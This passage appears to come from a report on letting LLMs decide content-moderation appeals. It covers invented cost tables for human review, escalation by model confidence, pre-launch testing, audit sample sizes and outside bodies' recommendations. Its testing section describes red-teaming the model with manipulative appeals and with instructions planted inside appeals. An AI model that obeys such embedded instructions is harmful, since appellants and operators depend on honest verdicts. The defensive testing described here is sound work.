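At eight minutes per case, the review takes about 1,333 hours, or nearly seven hours for each mistake it removes on balance. At 30 seconds per case, it takes about 83 hours, but reviewers will probably catch fewer mistakes.

| Reviewer (invented) | Hours | Mistakes corrected | Correct verdicts spoiled | Mistakes left |
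|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,150 |
| Eight minutes, corrects 40%, spoils 3% | 1,333 | 460 | 266 | 956 |
| 30 seconds, corrects 15%, spoils 3% | 83 | 173 | 266 | 1,243 |
| 30 seconds, approves everything | 83 | 0 | 0 | 1,150 |

The hurried reviewer in the third row leaves more wrong verdicts than one who approves everything. A reviewer with a 3% rate of spoiled verdicts has to correct more than 23% of the model's mistakes to reduce the total number of wrong verdicts.

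The 40% is in line with the better experimental results. Agudo's participants were right in 34% to 43% of the cases where the system was wrong, and Beck's caught 31% of the rule errors. The 3% may be too low. Gosciak's caseworkers answered wrongly 27% of the time after seeing a correct suggestion, although those questions were hard and had four or five options instead of two.

The total also doesn't show who benefits. The 1,150 mistakes are 450 wrongful refusals and 700 wrongful grants. If the eight-minute reviewer treats both kinds alike, about 347 people still lose appeals they should have won. If the reviewer defers to harsh machdecisions, as Goulas and colleagues observed, and corrects only 20% of the wrongful refusals, the number is about 437, close to the 450 with no reviewer.

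Human review is harder to justify when the model is more accurate. Suppose the model's mistakes fall to 300 in 10,000 verdicts, and the reviewer still changes wrong and right verdicts at the same rates as before. The reviewer corrects 120 mistakes but changes 291 correct verdicts to wrong ones, raising the total number of mistakes from 300 to 471. To improve on this model, a reviewer would have to be more than 32 times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one, compared with about eight times for the original model.

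## How should such a system be designed and tested?

Human reviewers who check every verdict of an accurate model can add more mistakes than they remove. An operator therefore has to choose which appeals reviewers see and what they may decide. It also has to test the whole system, including the reviewers, before appellants depend on it.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the invented example with 10,000 appeals, the model grants 3,250 (700 of them wrongly) and refuses 6,750 (450 of them wrongly). The table is based on the same assumptions about the reviewer as before: they spend eight minutes on each appeal, correct 40% of the wrong verdicts they see, and overturn 3% of the correct ones.

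| Arrangement (invented figures) | Reviewer hours | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sorts, people decide | 1,333 | Depends on the people | Depends on the people |
| The model drafts, people sign | 1,333 | 347 | 609 |
| The model may grant, only a person may refuse | 900 | 270 | 889 |
| The model decides, people audit about 2,100 verdicts | 281 | 450 | 700 |

If the model only sorts appeals, reviewers see no recommended verdict that could sway them. But nothing checks the reviewers' decisions or the order of the queue, and a badly sorted appeal can wait for months. This design costs nearly as much as having no model, so it suits permanent bans and refused benefits, where a mistake does the most damage.

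If the model drafts decisions and people sign them, any mistake the reviewer overlooks gets through. Drafting saves the most time on long files, such as the hearing transcripts in Nevada's unemployment appeals. Kath and colleagues describe a similar use, in which models summarise long comment threads for moderators. There is little to summarise in the football supporter's post and 120-word appeal.

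Letting the model grant appeals on its own, while a person decides the rest, protects appellants best because nobody is refused without human review. But nobody catches the model's wrongful grants, and the reviewer adds another 189 mistakes. The total of 1,159 mistakes is slightly higher than with no reviewer. The arrangement therefore makes sense only if a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful grant.

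Letting the model grant appeals without human review also rewards manipulation. A dishonest appellant who fools the model faces no further check, and one who fails still gets a hearing from a person. If persuasive writing doubled the model's wrongful grants to 1,400, the total would rise from 889 to about 1,570, compared with a rise from 609 to about 1,010 when people sign every verdict. The arrangement suits easily reversed decisions, such as restoring a single post, and it needs random checks of grants. In the EU, Article 20 of the DSA may forbid it, since the article makes no exception for successful complaints.

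To limit the abuse, Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety, suggest reserving mandatory human review for established accounts that people run. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, they point out that human review is expensive, while one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts per second. They accept that platforms may have to sanction mass-produced accounts in bulk. This would be hard on real people with new accounts, whose accounts can look much like the mass-produced ones.

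If the model decides appeals and people audit a sample, the audit shows how often the model is wrong but helps only the appellants in the sample. This is the cheapest arrangement, and it suits low-stakes appeals, provided that anyone who loses can still ask for a person. The supporter's platform could let the model decide appeals over single posts, with audits, and have a person decide every appeal against a suspension.

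### When should the model pass a case on?

An operator can also divide the work case by case, with the model deciding the clear appeals and people the doubtful ones. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives a cost model for moderation that carries over to appeals. If *q* is the probability that an appeal deserves to succeed, the expected costs are

- granting: (1 − *q*) × the cost of a wrongful grant
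- refusing: *q* × the cost of a wrongful refusal
- passing it on: the cost of a human review.

The system picks whichever option has the lowest expected loss: refusing the appeal, granting it or sending it to a human reviewer. Suppose a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 40, a wrongful grant as 10 and a review as 2. If *q* is the probability that the appeal should be granted, the model should refuse without review only when *q* is below 5% and grant without review only when it is above 80%. If a review counts as 4, those limits move to 10% and 60%, so people review fewer cases and more mistakes go uncorrected. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right, and fewer cases are worth sending to a reviewer who makes mistakes.

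The rule needs a trustworthy estimate of *q*, but models are usually overconfident. Hu tested small open models and found that all six general-purpose ones were overconfident. Rescaling their probabilities using labelled cases reduced the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but didn't change which cases the models were least sure of.

That ranking determines which cases reach a person. When Hu removed the least confident half of the cases, as if for human review, the best model's error rate on the remaining half was 4.4%, down from 13.6% on all cases. For the model that ranked cases worst, it was still 24.7%, down from about 32%. The best model's figures imply that it was wrong on about 23% of the removed cases, so human review reduces errors only if people do better than that on the same cases.

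Hu measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its verdict, which was the best signal of mistakes for all six models. The model's confidence score stated in words and agreement between repeated runs were weaker signals, but the stated score is useful when the provider hides the probabilities.

Combining several signals of possible error can work better than relying on one. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a simple statistical model to predict when a moderation model was wrong. It used the verdict's probability, the moderation model's stated confidence, and two extra answers that model could give: that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy was unclear. On about 900 judgments by GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong, the combined method passed 148 cases to people, while the best single signal passed on 331. The cost figures in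 the paper imply that each method caught roughly 100 of the 150 mistakes. The improvement was smaller on a set of videos and absent for some models.

Bachar and colleagues report that the combined method cut the expected cost from $132 to $38. They subtracted the value of every mistake caught from both figures, but subtracted nothing from their $127 figure for trusting the model throughout. Counting only the reviews and the remaining mistakes, the combined method costs about $123, which is only slightly less than using no review at all. The saving is small because they priced a review at 64% of a mistake, so a review is worth its cost only when the model is more likely wrong than right.

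The two extra answers may also help send appeals to the right person. An appeal with too little evidence needs a reviewer who can look for more, while an appeal that exposes a gap in the policy should go to whoever writes the rules. For factual questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes that an uncertain model search for evidence and judge again before passing the case to a person. In an appeal over a hacked account, the model could search the login records.

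A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether people would disagree. Yadav tested a cheap model that returns probabilities on 142,658 comments, each labelled by several people. The model was often very sure about sarcastic or coded comments that split the raters. Its confidence was no better than chance at identifying the most disputed comments, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and picking out comments with several uncertain answers scored 0.75. On a sample of 435 comments, the advantage shrank to 0.61 against 0.56, and specialist moderation models did not benefit from this method.

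The model's own confidence, however, was the better signal for finding serious mistakes. An operator that wants people to decide both the likely mistakes and the contested cases therefore needs two signals. The narrower questions about the supporter's post might be whether she was quoting someone and whether she condemned the words.

Agreement between different models is weaker evidence than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

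*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, so passing cases from a cheap model to a larger one gained little.

No confidence threshold catches an appeal that makes the model confidently wrong, which is what a skilled manipulator aims for, so people should also review a random sample of confident verdicts. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) sends a post to review when the model treats its mixed-language and plain English versions differently, but warns that this can raise new fairness problems, depending on whose posts are escalated. If the model is less sure about appeals in Hindi, people who write in Hindi will get more human attention but also wait longer.

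### Five tests before launch

The order of the tests matters because the later ones depend on the earlier results.

The operator first has experts decide a set of past appeals afresh, including refused ones, without seeing the original outcomes. At least two experts should judge each case independently, because their agreement shows how much accuracy anyone can expect. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, first measured agreement among people on 1,994 items (an average kappa of 0.80), then checked whether each model agreed with those people about as well as those people agreed with each other. Appeals on which the experts still disagree after discussion belong in a separate set, which the model should pass on rather than decide.

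Measuring a wrongful refusal rate of about 15% to within three percentage points takes roughly 540 deserving appeals. If 30% of appeals are deserving, the experts have to decide about 1,800. If two experts each spend eight minutes on every appeal, that is about 480 hours of work. The model should be compared with the current human process on the same cases, since that is the process it will replace.

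The next test runs every appeal several times with nothing changed. The resulting flip rate is the baseline for the remaining tests.

The third test should reorder the material, reword the instructions and swap the answer labels. Hu found that rewording the policy left a model's main type of error unchanged in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but swapping the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four. A model with this weakness might favour refusing an appeal only because refusal is option A.

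The fourth test should be counterfactual, comparing the model's decisions on pairs of appeals that differ only in name, dialect or signs of second-language writing. Some pairs should instead vary an identity that matters under the rule, such as the speaker's group when a slur is reclaimed, to check that the model takes it into account.

The last test measures whether strong arguments can persuade the model to reach the wrong outcome. The operator takes appeals that the experts refused, has a leading model write the best possible case for each, and counts how many more the model grants. Other versions should contain false claims, insistence without argument, and instructions addressed to the model. The operator should also rewrite deserving appeals clumsily, burying the decisive fact. This test comes last because it requires both the experts' answers and the baseline flip rate.

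If people will sign the model's drafts, they should also take part in the tests, and some of the drafts they review should contain known mistakes. Testing the model alone can't show how many mistakes the model and the people would miss together.

### What should stop a launch?

The operator should halt the launch if the model wrongly refuses more appellants than the current process does, either overall or in any large group of appellants who share a language. It should also do so if changing an appellant's apparent identity shifts verdicts mainly against one group, or if persuasive arguments win many more undeserved grants than the operator has said it can accept. A model that obeys instructions hidden in an appeal shouldn't grant appeals on its own.

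The limit should apply to the pessimistic end of the estimated range. Suppose the limit for wrongful refusals is 15% and the model wrongly refuses 70 of 540 deserving appeals, or 13%. The true rate could be as high as 15.8%, so the model hasn't passed. Even if none of 300 planted instructions works, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and real attackers will try things the testers didn't.

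Where to set the limits is what Yadav, writing about moderation thresholds, calls "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant". Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Zefr, estimated the cost of a mistake from the business a company loses when customers leave. That estimate is reasonable for a company's budget, but by this measure the supporter's account would be worth only what the platform earns from her. Someone locked out of years of messages and photographs loses much more.

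The people who gain from an early launch therefore shouldn't set the limits. For a public agency, the natural choice is the regulator or legislature responsible for the benefit. A platform could ask an outside body such as the Oversight Board to approve its limits. Whoever decides should publish the limits before the tests begin, because people can more easily excuse a result once they know it.

### Audits after launch

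Test cases go out of date as people learn what to write in their appeals, so the operator also has to audit a random sample of real verdicts. The sample has to include refused appeals, since few wrongful refusals are discovered otherwise.

In the invented example, 450 of 6,750 refusals are wrong, or 6.7%. The number of audits needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

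*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*².

For *p* = 0.067 and *d* = 0.015, this gives about 1,070 audits, which would take about 143 hours at eight minutes per case. If the audit finds a rate of 6.7%, the true rate probably lies between 5.2% and 8.2%. Widening the margin from 1.5 to three points reduces the number of audits to about 270.

The total number of appeals has little effect on how many audits are needed. About 920 are enough for 6,750 refusals, and about 1,070 for seven million, so a large platform needs to audit only a very small share of its refusals. But each language or group that needs its own estimate also needs its own sample, so ten languages require about 10,700 audits. For small languages, the operator can pool several months of data or accept a wider margin of error.

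The 6.7% is the share of refusals that are wrong, but a deserving appellant wants to know the chance of losing, which is 15% in the example. To calculate that chance, the operator has to audit grants as well as refusals. Auditing about 1,040 grants would measure the share that are wrongful (21.5%) to within 2.5 points. The samples of refusals and grants together make up the 2,100 or so audits in the first table.

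A larger sample doesn't correct for auditors' mistakes. If they overlook a fifth of the wrongful refusals and wrongly object to 3% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of 8.1% when the true rate is 6.7%. Auditors should decide without seeing the verdict, and a second auditor should repeat some of the cases. Kath and colleagues describe LLMs that audit moderation decisions for bias. Such models could help find suspicious cases, but one that shares the adjudicator's errors will approve them.

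Whenever the model, prompt or policy changes, the operator should repeat the five tests, running the old and new versions on the same cases. The audits then serve as a second check. With about 1,100 audited refusals under each version, the operator has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong refusals from 6.7% to 10%. The operator should keep the old version available until the new one has passed.

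### What outside bodies recommend

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, makes the strictest recommendation, that appeals be "promptly evaluated and decided by human moderators". This would allow a model to sort appeals or draft decisions, but not to grant an appeal. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), which sets out EFF's proposals for companies and lawmakers, also recommends auditing outside vendors and regularly auditing for bias, especially in languages with little training data and in conflict zones.

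When a platform receives millions of appeals a month, it is hard to have people decide them promptly. EFF's rule would also make the supporter wait for a person even if a model could immediately determine that she was right.

The Oversight Board would allow models a larger role. It asks for priority human review of borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban. It also wants appellants to see the reason for the ban and any exceptions that might apply, and it wants platforms to tell users what part automation played. The Board stated these as principles rather than formal recommendations to Meta because they come from a pilot case.

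Skeadas and colleagues want human review before a platform permanently bans an established account. They also ask for a fixed time limit on appeals and, ideally, published figures on AI errors and reversals. Since careful review takes time, they suggest considering temporary restrictions on the account.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, is more concerned about hateful posts that stay up. It warns that humour, disclaimers and coded language can make such posts look harmless to a model. An appeal that says "it was only a joke" would add another disclaimer, so designers who let the model grant appeals on its own should pay particular attention to these cases.

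Companies' stated practices meet some of these requests. YouTube says it reviews appeals manually, which would satisfy EFF if it applies to every appeal. Meta promises a human decision only on appeals against account closures. That falls short of EFF's rule for removed posts and of Skeadas and colleagues' request for human review before a ban.

The gap is wider on published evidence. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed Meta's plan but asked for independent oversight and regular audits of actual performance. They also urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. Meta has since reported only average improvements over human reviewers.

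The Oversight Board has early, confidential access to Meta's LLM-based enforcement system, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). In October the Board asked for public comments on when such systems should pass cases to people, how appeals should work and how to audit the models. It plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. So far, neither the Board nor EFF has proposed a maximum error rate.
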